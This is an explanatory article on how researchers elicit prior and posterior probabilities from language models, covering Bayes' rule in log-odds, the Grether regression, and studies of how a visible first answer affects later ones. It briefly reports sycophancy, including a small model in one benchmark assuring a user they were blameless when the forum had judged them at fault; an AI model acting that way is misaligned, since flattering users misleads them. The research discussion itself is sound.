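# Asking a language model for its prior and posterior in one conversation or in separate contexts

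## Priors, posteriors and the regression that compares them

Belief updating means revising a probability in light of new evidence. For example, a forecaster might give a new vaccine a 50% chance of working, then raise that to 73% after reading an interim report on its trial. Psychologists have measured how people do this since the 1960s, and economists since about 1980. Researchers now give similar tasks to large language models.

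The *prior report* is the probability a model gives before it receives a piece of evidence, and the *posterior report* is the probability it gives afterwards. A question and its evidence together form an *item*, and a study usually includes many items. Researchers can use the two reports to work out whether the model's probability changed as much as the evidence warranted, and whether it changed more after welcome news than after unwelcome news. How they ask for the reports can affect the result.

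### Where a stated probability comes from

A model's answer is based on its *context*, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including instructions, the user's questions and its own earlier replies in the same conversation. A new conversation starts with an empty context, so it includes nothing the model wrote elsewhere unless the surrounding software copies it in. A researcher can therefore ask for the posterior in a context that doesn't contain the model's stated prior. She can't do the same with a person who has just said "50%", because that person will remember the answer when she asks the next question.

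Within a context, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T) and picks a token at random according to them, which is called *sampling*. Lowering T, the *temperature*, concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks the top one.

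A probability stated by a language model is one draw from a distribution of possible answers. Suppose the model is asked for the vaccine's chance of working and, at the point where it writes the number, assigns a probability of 0.5 to "50", 0.3 to "60" and 0.2 to "45". Asking the same question in ten fresh contexts will then return a mixture of the three. If the model writes out some reasoning first, the variation starts earlier, because a different opening sentence can lead to a different argument and so to a different number. At temperature zero, the model in the example would answer "50" every time, which hides the fact that half of the probability was on other numbers.

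### Bayes' rule on the log-odds scale

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It takes its simplest form in odds, the ratio p/(1-p) of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

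L1 = L0 + λ

Here L0 and L1 are the *log-odds*, ln(p/(1-p)), of the prior and the posterior, and λ is the *log likelihood ratio*. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, +1 to about 73%, and -1 to about 27%. The scale is unbounded in both directions.

With a prior of 30% and evidence three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the prior log-odds are ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85 and λ = ln 3 = 1.10. Their sum is 0.25, which converts back to a posterior of 56%. The same evidence raises a prior of 95% to only 98%. Both updates are correct, although the first is about eight times as large in percentage points. Researchers therefore compare beliefs in log-odds, where evidence of a given strength should produce the same shift whatever the prior.

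The rule's result is only as accurate as λ. In the classic laboratory task, the experimenter can calculate λ exactly. The psychologist Ward Edwards described a version in 1968 with two urns of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. Each of the four surplus red chips adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to λ, so λ = 3.39 and the probability of the mostly red urn is 97%. For evidence in ordinary prose, λ can't be calculated this way. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had a language model rate how strongly statements in testimony from historical London criminal trials bore on guilt, then checked its ratings against those of human volunteers. Errors in such ratings carry over into any estimate that uses them to measure how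 strongly a model responds to evidence.

### The Grether regression

Edwards reported that most people, faced with his urns, guess around 70% or 80%. In log-odds that is a movement of 0.85 to 1.39 where the evidence warranted 3.39, between a quarter and two fifths of the proper distance. To put a figure on such departures across many items, researchers let the prior and the evidence each carry a weight of their own:

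L1 = b·L0 + c·λ

They then estimate b, the *prior coefficient*, and c, the *evidence coefficient*, by regression, usually with an error term and sometimes a constant. For a Bayesian, both coefficients equal 1.

The equation goes back to the economist Grether (1980). His paper, *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, tested a claim by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people ignore prior information when they revise their beliefs. Grether told his subjects the prior probability of each of two possible sources, showed them six draws and asked them to guess which source the draws came from. Because the subjects gave no probabilities, he fitted a logistic version of the equation. Later researchers asked for probabilities and ran the regression on those directly. The claim held for subjects who were inexperienced or had no money at stake, but the evidence was less clear for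 the others.

A value of b below 1 means *base-rate neglect*, where the answer reflects too little of what was known beforehand. In a well-known puzzle, 15% of a city's cabs are green and the rest are blue. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that a green cab caused an accident. The probability that the cab was green is 41%, but when the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high-school graduates, their most common answer was 80%. The equation yields 80% for b = 0 and c = 1, the extreme case of neglect.

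A value of c below 1 means *conservatism*, or under-inference: the evidence moves the belief in the right direction but not far enough. The two faults can occur together, and in a single item they can partly cancel. With the earlier prior of 30% and λ of 1.10, a Bayesian arrives at 56%. Someone with b = 0.6 and c = 1 arrives at 64%, because they give the low prior too little weight, and someone with b = 1 and c = 0.4 arrives at 40%. Someone with both faults arrives at 48%. A researcher can't identify the mixture from a single posterior, so she needs items that vary in both prior and evidence. People in urn experiments have mostly had both coefficients below 1.

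When evidence is uninformative, λ is zero and the equation reduces to L1 = b·L0, so b can be measured directly. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave participants a story about a theft with two suspects and included some clues that were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty. A Bayesian would not change their probability after such a clue, but participants changed theirs 76% of the time, often to exactly 50%, which amounts to b = 0 for that step. When the experimenters replaced these clues with a message saying there was no new information, the resets to 50% almost vanished. Participants still changed their number 62% of the time, and the average change was about five percentage points, counting unchanged answers as zero. A measured change between two reports can therefore include some drift that new information did not cause.

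Cheng and colleagues apply the regression to language models in its original form, with the two coefficients as exponents on probabilities. They found that larger models, including GPT-5 (2025), could roughly follow a prescribed pair of coefficients when the prompt contained the equation, but small models could not. With no instruction about updating, the larger models' posteriors correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones on items whose pieces of evidence were approximately independent. An estimate of b or c therefore applies to a model under a particular prompt and may differ under another.

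### Good news, bad news and the asymmetry

The regression so far has used one coefficient for all evidence, but two studies of people gave reason to use separate ones for good and bad news. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave subjects objective information about their own intelligence and beauty. After good news, subjects' inferences were fairly close to Bayes' rule. After bad news, they took too little account of the signal's strength, and their revisions were much harder to predict. Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, found that subjects gave positive feedback about their ability substantially more weight than negative feedback, and also updated too little overall. Both teams ran a control task in which subjects' self-image was not at stake. The direction of the news made no difference in Eil and Rao's control, and both biases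 were much weaker in the other study's control. That comparison is the best reason to think that much of the effect came from the wish to think well of oneself rather than from a general quirk in how people handle numbers that go up.

To capture such a pattern, the regression needs *valence terms*:

L1 = b·L0 + c_good·λ·G + c_bad·λ·(1-G)

G equals 1 when the evidence is favourable and 0 when it is unfavourable, so the two kinds of evidence have separate coefficients, c_good and c_bad. The *asymmetry*, A, is c_good minus c_bad, and it is positive when favourable evidence has more effect. The meaning of "favourable" is obvious when people judge their own intelligence, but for a language model the researcher has to define it, for instance as outcomes that most people would welcome. She should choose the definition before she sees any answers.

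The simplest case needs no regression software. Let the prior be 50%, so that L0 = 0, and let the good and the bad news be equally strong. A panel has reviewed the vaccine trial, and such panels are right 73% of the time whether or not the vaccine works. A favourable verdict then has λ = +0.99 and an unfavourable one λ = -0.99, which can be rounded to +1 and -1. With the strength taken as 1, the distance the model moves is itself the evidence coefficient, and the asymmetry is the upward movement minus the downward movement:

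A = (L_good - L0) - (L0 - L_bad) = L_good + L_bad - 2·L0

L_good and L_bad are the posterior log-odds after the two verdicts. Suppose the model answers 73% after the favourable verdict and 31% after the unfavourable one, where a Bayesian would answer 73% and 27%. The log-odds of the model's answers are near +0.99 and -0.80, so c_good is 0.99, c_bad is 0.80 and A is about 0.19. The model has updated by the full Bayesian amount on the favourable verdict and by about four fifths of it on the unfavourable one. For evidence of a different strength, one divides the sum by the absolute value of λ.

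Each condition in this example rules out another explanation. If the prior were 80% and b were 0.9, this slight base-rate neglect would lower both posteriors, and the same formula would return about -0.09 for a model whose evidence coefficients were still 0.99 and 0.80. A 50% prior also separates valence from confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with what one already believes, because a 50% prior favors neither verdict. The good and bad news need to be equally strong because people under-infer more from strong evidence than from weak, so stronger good news could by itself push c_good below c_bad.

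One rival explanation remains. Suppose a model gives good and bad news the same weight of 0.90, but its log-odds drift upward by 0.10 whenever it reads any report about the vaccine. Its posteriors are +1.00 and -0.80, or 73% and 31%, the same as the asymmetric model's. A researcher can distinguish the two models by adding reports with no bearing on the question, which would move only the drifting model. Varying the strength of the evidence also works, because the drift stays the same size while a true asymmetry grows with λ. A neutral control like those in the human studies also helps, but only against drift that appears in both tasks.

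All of these calculations take L0 as known. In Grether's experiment it was known because he announced the prior himself. A researcher can do the same with a language model by writing "the chance is 50%" into the question, but she then learns only how the model handles a supplied number, not what it would have believed without one. To study that belief she has to ask for it, as one must with people's beliefs about their own abilities, and the regression requires both L0 and L1 for the same item. If she asks for both in one conversation, the prior report is in the context when the model gives its posterior and may pull the second answer towards the first. If she asks in two fresh contexts, the prior report can't affect the posterior, but she has two sets of draws and no rule for pairing individual prior and posterior answers.

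## The two designs and the forms between them

Ways of asking for the posterior differ mainly in how much of the earlier exchange is still in the context when the model answers. In *same-dialogue elicitation*, the researcher asks for the posterior in the conversation where the model stated its prior, so the prior is still in the context. In *separate-context elicitation*, she asks for the prior and the posterior in separate, fresh conversations, and neither contains text the model wrote in the other. Three other forms keep part of the earlier exchange or rearrange it.

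Suppose the researcher asks "What is the chance that this vaccine works?" and the model replies "50%". Her evidence is the expert panel's favourable verdict on the trial. The table shows the text that comes before the model's posterior in each design.

| Design | Sample context at the moment the model states its posterior |
|---|---|
| Same dialogue, prior visible | "What is the chance that this vaccine works?", the model's reply "50%", then "A panel has reviewed the trial and its verdict is favourable. What is the chance now?" |
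| Separate contexts | "A panel has reviewed the trial and its verdict is favourable. What is the chance that this vaccine works?" |
| Same dialogue, prior masked | The first question, the placeholder "[answer recorded]" where the reply stood, then the verdict and "What is the chance now?" |
| Branching | The first question and the reply "50%", then the favourable verdict in one copy of the conversation and an unfavourable one in the other, each followed by "What is the chance now?" |
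| Single reply | "A panel has reviewed the trial and its verdict is favourable. Give the chance that the vaccine works before this verdict and after it", then the model's own opening words, "Before: 50%. After:" |

In separate contexts, the model can't see its stated prior of 50% when it gives its posterior, but the two questions have to match word for word apart from the evidence. A different date or a longer introduction in one question can shift the answer by itself, and repeating the questions many times won't remove that shift.

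Masking is an intermediate design between the same dialogue and separate contexts. The researcher records the model's first answer, then replaces it in the transcript with a placeholder. The first question and the conversation layout remain, so comparing the masked and unmasked versions isolates the effect of the answer. Comparing same-dialogue and separate-context results directly can't isolate this effect, because the layout also changes.

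Layout can change a model's estimates considerably. In *BayesBench*, a set of tests of how models revise beliefs over a conversation, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of coin flips and measured the probability they gave to heads on the next one. One format put the whole series in a single fresh prompt. The other put each flip in its own message, with "Noted." in place of each model reply. The researchers read the model's estimate from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, so no estimate entered the conversation. The two formats still gave different results, especially for small models. A Qwen model with three billion parameters missed the Bayesian answer by an average of 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten, and 18 with all hundred in one message. The gap between formats shrank in larger models, and the researchers report no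 such effect when each message held a complete item rather than a single flip. With a small model and very short messages, however, an effect of layout alone could be mistaken for an effect of the visible prior.

The placeholder may have its own effect. A transcript in which the model answers a question about a coin with "Noted." is odd, and the model may continue the pattern.

Branching works well for studying the good-news/bad-news asymmetry. The researcher saves the conversation after the model has said "50%" and continues it twice, once with each verdict, so both posteriors start from the same L0. In two independent conversations, the model might give a prior of 50% in one and 60% in the other, and part of the difference between the posteriors would come from the priors. The researcher can also continue each branch many times to see how much the posterior varies after the same prior.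 The model can still see its prior in both branches, however, and any influence this has may be stronger in one than in the other.

Asking for both numbers in a single reply takes the fewest model calls, but the results are the hardest to interpret. The verdict is already in the context when the model writes its "before" number, so that number is a reconstruction of what the model would have said without the verdict. The model then writes the "after" number with that reconstruction also in context. Asking for two numbers also suggests that they should differ.

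A related design asks only for the direction of change, not for probabilities. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested models on questions from Metaculus, a site where people post probabilities for future events. When one eight-billion-parameter model gave a probability without a news item and another with it, the direction of change matched that of the human forecasters in 34% of cases. When the same model was asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, it matched in 49%. A model can apparently judge the direction of an update better than its probabilities reflect. Questions answered in a single reply draw on that judgement, so they are a weak guide to how far the model's stated probability will move.

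### What else carries over

If a researcher masks the model's prior of 50% but leaves in the two paragraphs the model wrote to defend it, the model can infer its earlier opinion from them almost as well as from the number.

Another part of *BayesBench* shows the difference. Samanta and colleagues took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A second model played the poster and revealed the story message by message, while the model under test replied as an adviser. After each message, the researchers measured the tested model's probability that the poster was at fault, using a side question that they never added to the conversation. The model could therefore see its earlier replies but no verdict. Some of those replies took sides. One small model assured a poster that they had done nothing wrong, though the forum had judged them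 at fault. Models gave a lower probability of fault in these conversations than when they received the same facts with neutral acknowledgements in between. The bias was strongest early on, and the larger models reduced it as evidence accumulated.

The adviser's earlier replies are one plausible cause, but the experiment changed other things too. The second model had reworded the facts, and the two groups had different *system prompts*, the instructions a developer places before the user's first message. One prompt told the model to respond only with a letter, and the other told it to hold a conversation, ask questions and not simply agree. System prompts also apply in fresh contexts, so using separate contexts does not remove their effect. If the prompts for the prior and the posterior differ, the effect of that difference will appear in the regression as updating.

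Reasoning text makes "same dialogue" ambiguous. Many current models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Some providers delete this working from the context when the next user message arrives, and others keep it. If the provider deletes it, the model sees only its earlier answer of "50%" when it gives its posterior. If the provider keeps it, the model also sees the argument that led to that answer and can fit the panel's verdict into it. Two laboratories that follow the same written protocol with different providers could therefore get different results, and it isn't obvious which version would keep the model closer to its first answer. A researcher can reduce the problem by allowing only a number as the visible reply, but she still has to find out whether the provider keeps the hidden working, or run the model herself.

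Some chat applications have a memory feature that stores notes about a user's earlier conversations and inserts them into new ones, so contexts that look separate in the transcript may not be. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite this memory as one reason text builds up in a model's context without any action by the user. If a researcher collects priors through her ordinary account in the morning and posteriors in the afternoon, the contexts for the posteriors may contain a summary of the priors. She can avoid this by switching memory off, or by using a programming interface and sending each question with no stored conversation attached.

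### What each design measures

In the previous section's example, the model answered 50%, 60% or 45% with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives an average prior of 52%. Suppose that in fresh contexts that include the favourable verdict, the model's answers average 73%. Separate-context elicitation compares these two distributions, and in this case the evidence raised the average answer by 21 points.

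In the same dialogue there is a distribution of posteriors for each prior the model might have stated. Say the posteriors average 68% after a stated 50%, 76% after 60%, and 63% after 45%. Weighted by how often each prior occurs, they average about 69%, a rise of only 17 points. In symbols, with q for the question, e for the evidence and r for the stated prior, the designs sample from different distributions:

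Separate contexts: p(answer | q) and p(answer | q, e)

Same dialogue: p(answer | q) and then p(answer | q, r, e)

Both figures are correct. The 21 points measure how much the evidence changes the model's answer, and the 17 points measure how far the answer moves after the model has stated a prior. The two would agree on average if the stated prior had no influence and the prompts were otherwise the same. Masking the prior replaces r with a placeholder, which shows how much of the four-point gap disappears when the number is removed.

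The distributions have to come from repeated sampling. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) instead asked models how many times out of ten they would call a claim true, then compared each posterior with the one that Bayes' rule implies from the model's other answers. The root-mean-square gap averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.31 when models stated a probability directly. The "out of ten" answers were therefore less consistent with each other than the stated probabilities were. The result doesn't show that models misjudge their own variability, because the study didn't check these answers against ten actual repetitions.

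When the model's earlier "50%" is no evidence about whether the vaccine works, one could argue that the separate-context figure is the true update and that the visible prior contaminates the single-conversation figure. But if the model reached 50% after long reasoning that the provider has since deleted, the number is all that remains of that reasoning, and giving it some weight is sensible.

The opposite argument is that updating means revising an earlier answer, so only the same-conversation design contains an update. In a fresh context, the model that answers 73% never said 50% and has nothing to revise. But the prior that the model revises in a single conversation depends partly on sampling. The 50% was one draw among several, and on another run the model would have given 60% and revised that instead.

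Both arguments depend on the model having a single belief that the right method would uncover. Atwell and colleagues instead treat stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments" that need not correspond to any internal state. If that interpretation is right, a researcher should choose the design that matches the setting where the behaviour she cares about will occur, and that could be either design.

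Same-dialogue elicitation is the right design for studying an assistant that revises a forecast within one chat. For example, a user might ask about the vaccine, read "50%", and paste in the panel's verdict an hour later. He'll act on the model's next number, which it will produce with the 50% in its context. In the invented figures, posteriors after a stated 50% average 68%, whereas a researcher who had measured separate contexts would have predicted 73%. A researcher using the same-dialogue design should keep the assistant's full replies in the conversation, because the user's chat will contain them. The design would mislead her about users who paste in the verdict with their first question and never ask for a prior.

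Separate contexts suit a benchmark of what a model would say without an earlier forecast in its prompt. Suppose a company sends a question and the day's news to a fresh context every morning and publishes the answer. Its readers will see the separate-context posterior of 73%. If the researcher had asked for a prior first, she would have reported 69% and attributed to the model a shortfall that her own question caused. If the company starts including yesterday's forecast in the prompt, the benchmark will no longer describe its system.

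### How published studies asked

Readers can easily miss which design a published study used, because authors tend to call the two reports "before" and "after" whether or not the first answer was in the model's context when it gave the second.

EvolveCast, the benchmark in the paper by Yuan and colleagues, is a separate-context study. It pairs 1,613 forecasting questions and news items, and the researchers ran each question once without the news and once with it. Their template for the second run doesn't include the first forecast, so the model has no earlier view in its context to revise, although they write that the procedure mirrors a forecaster who forms a view and later revises it. They compare the model's changes with those of the Metaculus community, whose members could look back at their earlier forecasts. Their finding that models respond too weakly to news therefore concerns the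 difference between two forecasts made in separate contexts. A model that could see its own earlier forecast might change it even less, or might change it more sensibly, but the experiment didn't test this.

The two prompts also have different dates, the day of the question in the first and the day of the news in the second. If the question is whether a regulator will approve the vaccine by December, moving the date from June to October should lower the probability even without news. The human forecasts span the same interval, so the comparison with people accounts for this effect. A Grether regression on the same data would account for it only if λ covered the passage of time as well as the news item.

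*BASIL* probably used separate contexts too. Atwell and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, and ask each model for a prior, a posterior, and the probabilities of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. Every question template opens with the same introduction and none includes an earlier answer, but the paper doesn't explicitly say that each question went to a fresh conversation. This matters for the results because a model with its other three answers in context could calculate the posterior from them, and would then look more consistent than a model that had to produce each number independently.

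*BASIL*'s baseline posterior question begins "Suppose we know that the following happens", so the model considers the evidence as a supposition. A Bayesian gives a claim the same probability when supposing some evidence as after learning it. Whether language models do the same has to be tested, and a researcher who wants to predict how a model reacts to real news should present it as news.

*BayesBench* mixes several designs, so its results are hard to interpret without knowing which task they come from. The coin task has a separate-context version, with all the flips in a fresh prompt, and a masked version, with "Noted." as the model's reply. In another task, the model reads a person's ratings one at a time and decides which of four user types the person is. Samanta and colleagues inserted the model's own most recent guess, such as "Profile 2", as its reply after each rating. This is same-dialogue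 elicitation with a visible answer, although the answer is a category without a probability. The models put less weight on the correct type than the Bayesian reference did. Their visible guesses may have contributed, but the reference also used more detailed information about the four types, so the two effects can't be separated. The Reddit task hides the model's verdicts but leaves its conversational replies visible.

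Geng and colleagues asked models the same question before and after they debated, faced persuasion, read or did research. They define the first answer as one given with an empty context and the second as one given with the accumulated context. Their main text doesn't say whether that context includes the first answer, so we can't tell from it which design the study used. This matters less for the debates, because each model argues for an assigned side and has its own arguments in context either way. In the reading task, the first answer may be all the model wrote about the question, and having it in context could have reduced the shifts in opinion that the study reports.

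A paper can prevent this uncertainty with one sentence. For example, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues state in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* that they elicited priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate conversations.

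## How a visible first answer changes the second

In the invented vaccine figures, the model's posteriors averaged 73% in fresh contexts and 68% in conversations where it had already answered "50%". The visible prior seems to have reduced the update by five percentage points. Whether a researcher should correct for this difference depends on its cause, which could be consistency pressure, anchoring, copying, or a sensible use of the first answer as information.

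*Consistency pressure* is a model's tendency to keep to an answer because it gave that answer itself. It should disappear if the transcript attributes the same "50%" to someone else. *Anchoring* draws a later estimate toward a visible number, whoever supplied it. An anchored model would still estimate less than 73% even if the 50% came from a random-number generator.

Copying is a cruder effect, in which the model repeats its earlier text without working on the new question, so it answers "50%" whatever the panel decided. Occasional copying can produce the same average as a slight pull toward the prior in every conversation. If the model copied its prior in 22% of conversations and answered about 73% in the others, its posteriors would average about 68%. The individual answers would distinguish the two, because copying would produce a spike at exactly 50% and a cluster around 73%, with little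 in between.

Using the first answer as information isn't necessarily a fault, as the case of deleted reasoning showed. A number that the model gave at once deserves much less weight. Such an answer depends only on the question, the model's weights and a random draw, so with t for the truth of the claim, q for the question and r for the first answer,

p(t | q, r) = p(t | q)

If the model can repeat its calculation exactly, as the equation assumes, the visible answer adds nothing, because the question is still in the context and the model can work out the right-hand side again. In practice, a change of layout can shift the result. Two noisy estimates from the same knowledge are usually better than one, so even an immediate answer could deserve a little weight in the next one.

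### Showing and hiding a first answer

The most direct evidence comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. After the model answered with a letter, a second message told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy of, for example, 70%, had also answered the question. The model then gave its final choice.

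In half the trials the transcript kept the model's reply, "My answer is b", and in the other half it read "My answer is xx", the masked design described in the previous section. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it, or was replaced by "xx", and the adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. Together these conditions made 36 versions of the second message. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could write its answer to suit each version. Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with twelve billion parameters, which answered 2,000 questions in every version.

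The team calculated the model's confidence from its scores for the tokens "a" and "b" instead of asking it for a probability. They used the exp(z/T) formula with T set to 3.3, so a gap of 3.3 between the scores gives a confidence of 73%, where T = 1 would give 96%. They chose 3.3 because, on 40,000 separate questions, it brought the model's confidence closest to its accuracy. The resulting prior confidence never appeared in the model's context. The team then tracked the confidence in the option the model chose first, even in trials where it ended up choosing the other one.

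Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first choice was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Most of the changes followed opposing advice, after which the model switched in 85.0% of hidden trials and 39.2% of visible ones. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. The rate for hidden answers without advice works out to about 12%, which is how often the model picks a different letter just because it is asked again. Averaged over all versions, seeing its first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*.

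The team judged each update by comparing the model's final confidence with the confidence that Bayes' rule gives. If the model starts with 75% confidence in "b" and an adviser with 70% accuracy says "a", the log-odds of "b" fall from 1.10 by 0.85, and the confidence should drop to 56%. The score in the table is the average of the model's final confidence minus the Bayesian one, so a positive score means the model was overconfident in its first answer, and a negative score means it was underconfident.

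| Advice and display | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, answer hidden | 0.001 | -0.079 | -0.154 |
| No advice, answer shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agreeing advice, answer hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | -0.015 |
| Agreeing advice, answer shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing advice, answer hidden | -0.300 | -0.338 | -0.312 |
| Opposing advice, answer shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | -0.250 |

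After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B scores -0.300 when its first answer is hidden and +0.086 when it is visible. With the same questions and advice, a researcher would report that the model abandons its answers too readily if she hid the first answer, and the opposite if she left it in the transcript.

The score clearly changes sign in only one of the three models, Gemma 3 27B, where it goes from -0.338 with the answer hidden to +0.007 with it visible. The near-zero score more likely reflects two errors cancelling, too strong a reaction to the advice and a boost from the visible answer, than almost perfect Bayesian updating. GPT-4o's score stays far below zero either way. Showing GPT-4o its answer raised the score by 0.29 when there was no advice but by only 0.06 when the advice opposed the answer. With opposing advice and its answer visible, GPT-4o switched in 83.8% of trials, nearly as often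 as when the answer was hidden. The team also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model whose token scores they could not access. It changed its answer in 42.6% of trials when the answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible.

The confidence added by a visible answer varies with the advice, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In Gemma 3 12B, the effect on the score was 0.04 with agreeing advice, 0.21 with none and 0.39 with opposing advice. Part of this variation comes from the probability scale, since a confidence already above 90% can hardly rise. The effect may be steadier on the log-odds scale. In a statistical model that the team fitted to four-option trivia questions, a visible answer added 1.35 to the log-odds, enough to raise a confidence of 50% to 79%. The fitted model's predictions were also close for mathematics questions that weren't used to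 fit it.

### Opposing advice counts for too much

When the first answer was hidden, the scores after opposing advice were strongly negative because the models gave that advice too much weight. Gemma 3 12B moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes when the adviser disagreed, but only 1.10 times as far when the adviser agreed. When the answer was visible, the model moved twice as far as it should have after opposing advice, even after the team subtracted the average boost from seeing the answer.

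The effect is most obvious with an adviser whose stated accuracy is 50%. The prompt explained that 50% is chance, so this advice should change nothing. But Gemma 3 12B followed it more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. Just below each threshold the model nearly always switched, and just above it the model mostly kept its answer. A Grether regression assumes a smooth response, so it would describe this abrupt change badly.

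Some of the difference between opposing and agreeing advice may arise because the team calculated the ratios in probabilities. A Bayesian who is 75% confident and hears from an adviser who is right 70% of the time drops to 56% after disagreement and rises to 87.5% after agreement. From the same starting point, the model's confidence can fall by at most 75 points, four times the Bayesian drop, but it can rise by at most 25 points, twice the Bayesian rise. A ratio in log-odds would have no such ceiling. The benchmark also treats the adviser's mistakes as independent of the model's, although the prompt describes an adviser with exactly the same training data. Two such models would tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement should count for less than the benchmark assumes.

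This imbalance differs from the good-news/bad-news asymmetry because "opposing" means contrary to the model's own first answer, not unwelcome. The two are easy to confuse in a study where models mostly start out optimistic. Bad news then opposes most first answers, so an overreaction to opposition would look like an overreaction to bad news.

### Which explanation fits

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments on the causes of the choice-supportive bias. To test whether the model was copying its first answer, they asked it to pick the even number out of two. The model could do this perfectly, so when the researchers replaced its visible answer with the other number, the transcript was certain to be wrong. The model moved away from the false answer in 74.5% of trials, but from its real answer in only 8.8%. Copying alone would have produced similar rates, so the model must have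 processed the question again.

This shows that copying isn't the whole explanation, but it may still be part of it. The model kept an obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of trials, although that figure covers all kinds of advice, some of which may have supported the error. A model may also correct a mistake about even numbers but copy its answer about an obscure town, where it has little else to go on. Copying may also have contributed to the rise in confidence, because the team measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters, and a tendency to repeat a letter raises that letter's probability. The team argues that copying couldn't explain the rise.

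The model might also keep a visible answer because that answer is in the context, while it has to recall the city's latitude from its weights. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and put all their latitudes into the prompt, so that the facts were as visible as the answer. The bias was about as large as before. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

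In the most direct test of anchoring, the researchers told the model that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The effect of visibility disappeared, and the model changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Anchoring should occur whoever supplied the answer, so this result is evidence against anchoring and for consistency pressure, as the researchers also concluded.

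The experiment is weaker evidence against the remaining explanation, that the model is using information sensibly. The prompt told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown. If a model treats its own earlier answer as fair evidence and another model's as poor evidence, the answer's source will affect its response even without any pressure to be consistent. Kumaran and colleagues allow for this when they describe visible answers as "proxies for the underlying evidence that generated them". Attributing the answer to a model with the same stated accuracy as the one being tested would separate the two explanations better.

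Their main experiment limits how much of the effect could be sensible. When there was no advice and the first answer was visible, Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer, so its accuracy stayed at about 75%. Its confidence roughly matched that accuracy at first, then rose by about 21 points to more than 90%. Useful information can raise confidence in some answers and lower it in others, but it can't justify higher average confidence in an unchanged set of answers.

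People show a similar bias. Kumaran and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon in which participants made a two-way choice about the direction of a field of moving dots, then estimated the direction itself. The choice strongly biased the estimates. In one model of this behaviour, the observer discards the rejected option after choosing, which saves the effort of keeping every possibility in mind but makes the estimate less accurate.

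### From a visible letter to a visible probability

The first answer in these experiments was a letter, while in a belief-updating study it is usually a probability. Changing "b" to "a" contradicts the first answer, but moving from 50% to 73% after the panel's verdict does not, because 50% may have been right given the information available at the time. Consistency pressure could therefore be weaker for probabilities than for choices.

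The effect could also have a different direction in studies that ask for probabilities. With no new evidence, a visible letter raised Gemma's confidence above its starting level. If the transcript had contained "75%" instead, both anchoring and consistency pressure would have predicted a second answer close to 75%. A prior of exactly 50% favours neither side, so choice-supportive bias would not apply. The figure of 0.21 therefore can't be used to correct same-dialogue studies that ask for probabilities. It also comes from token scores, which may behave differently from the numbers a model writes out, and from models released in 2024 and 2025.

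To test this effect on probabilities, one could compare the posteriors a model gives when its stated prior is visible and when it is masked. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how far probabilities move when the prior and the posterior come from separate calls. Models judged how likely an everyday statement was, either alone or with a further sentence that human annotators had marked as making it more or less likely. Across 15 combinations of model and settings, the added sentence moved the average probability by 16 to 29 points in the marked direction. This is a baseline without a visible prior, and repeating the test with the prior left in the transcript would show how much of that movement remains.

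Such a comparison needs identical wording in both versions. Jhang found that introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 combinations. An effect of this size could hide the five-point pull in the vaccine example or be mistaken for it. The wording in Kumaran and colleagues differs between versions. They tell the model in one version that it can see its original answer, and in the other that "xx" has replaced it. In both, they then offer the model the chance to change its original answer, even though the second version doesn't show that answer.

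Numbers supplied from outside can at least show how strongly a model anchors. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for factual quantities after showing them a number either 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. The prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. The *log anchoring index* compares the two resulting estimates:

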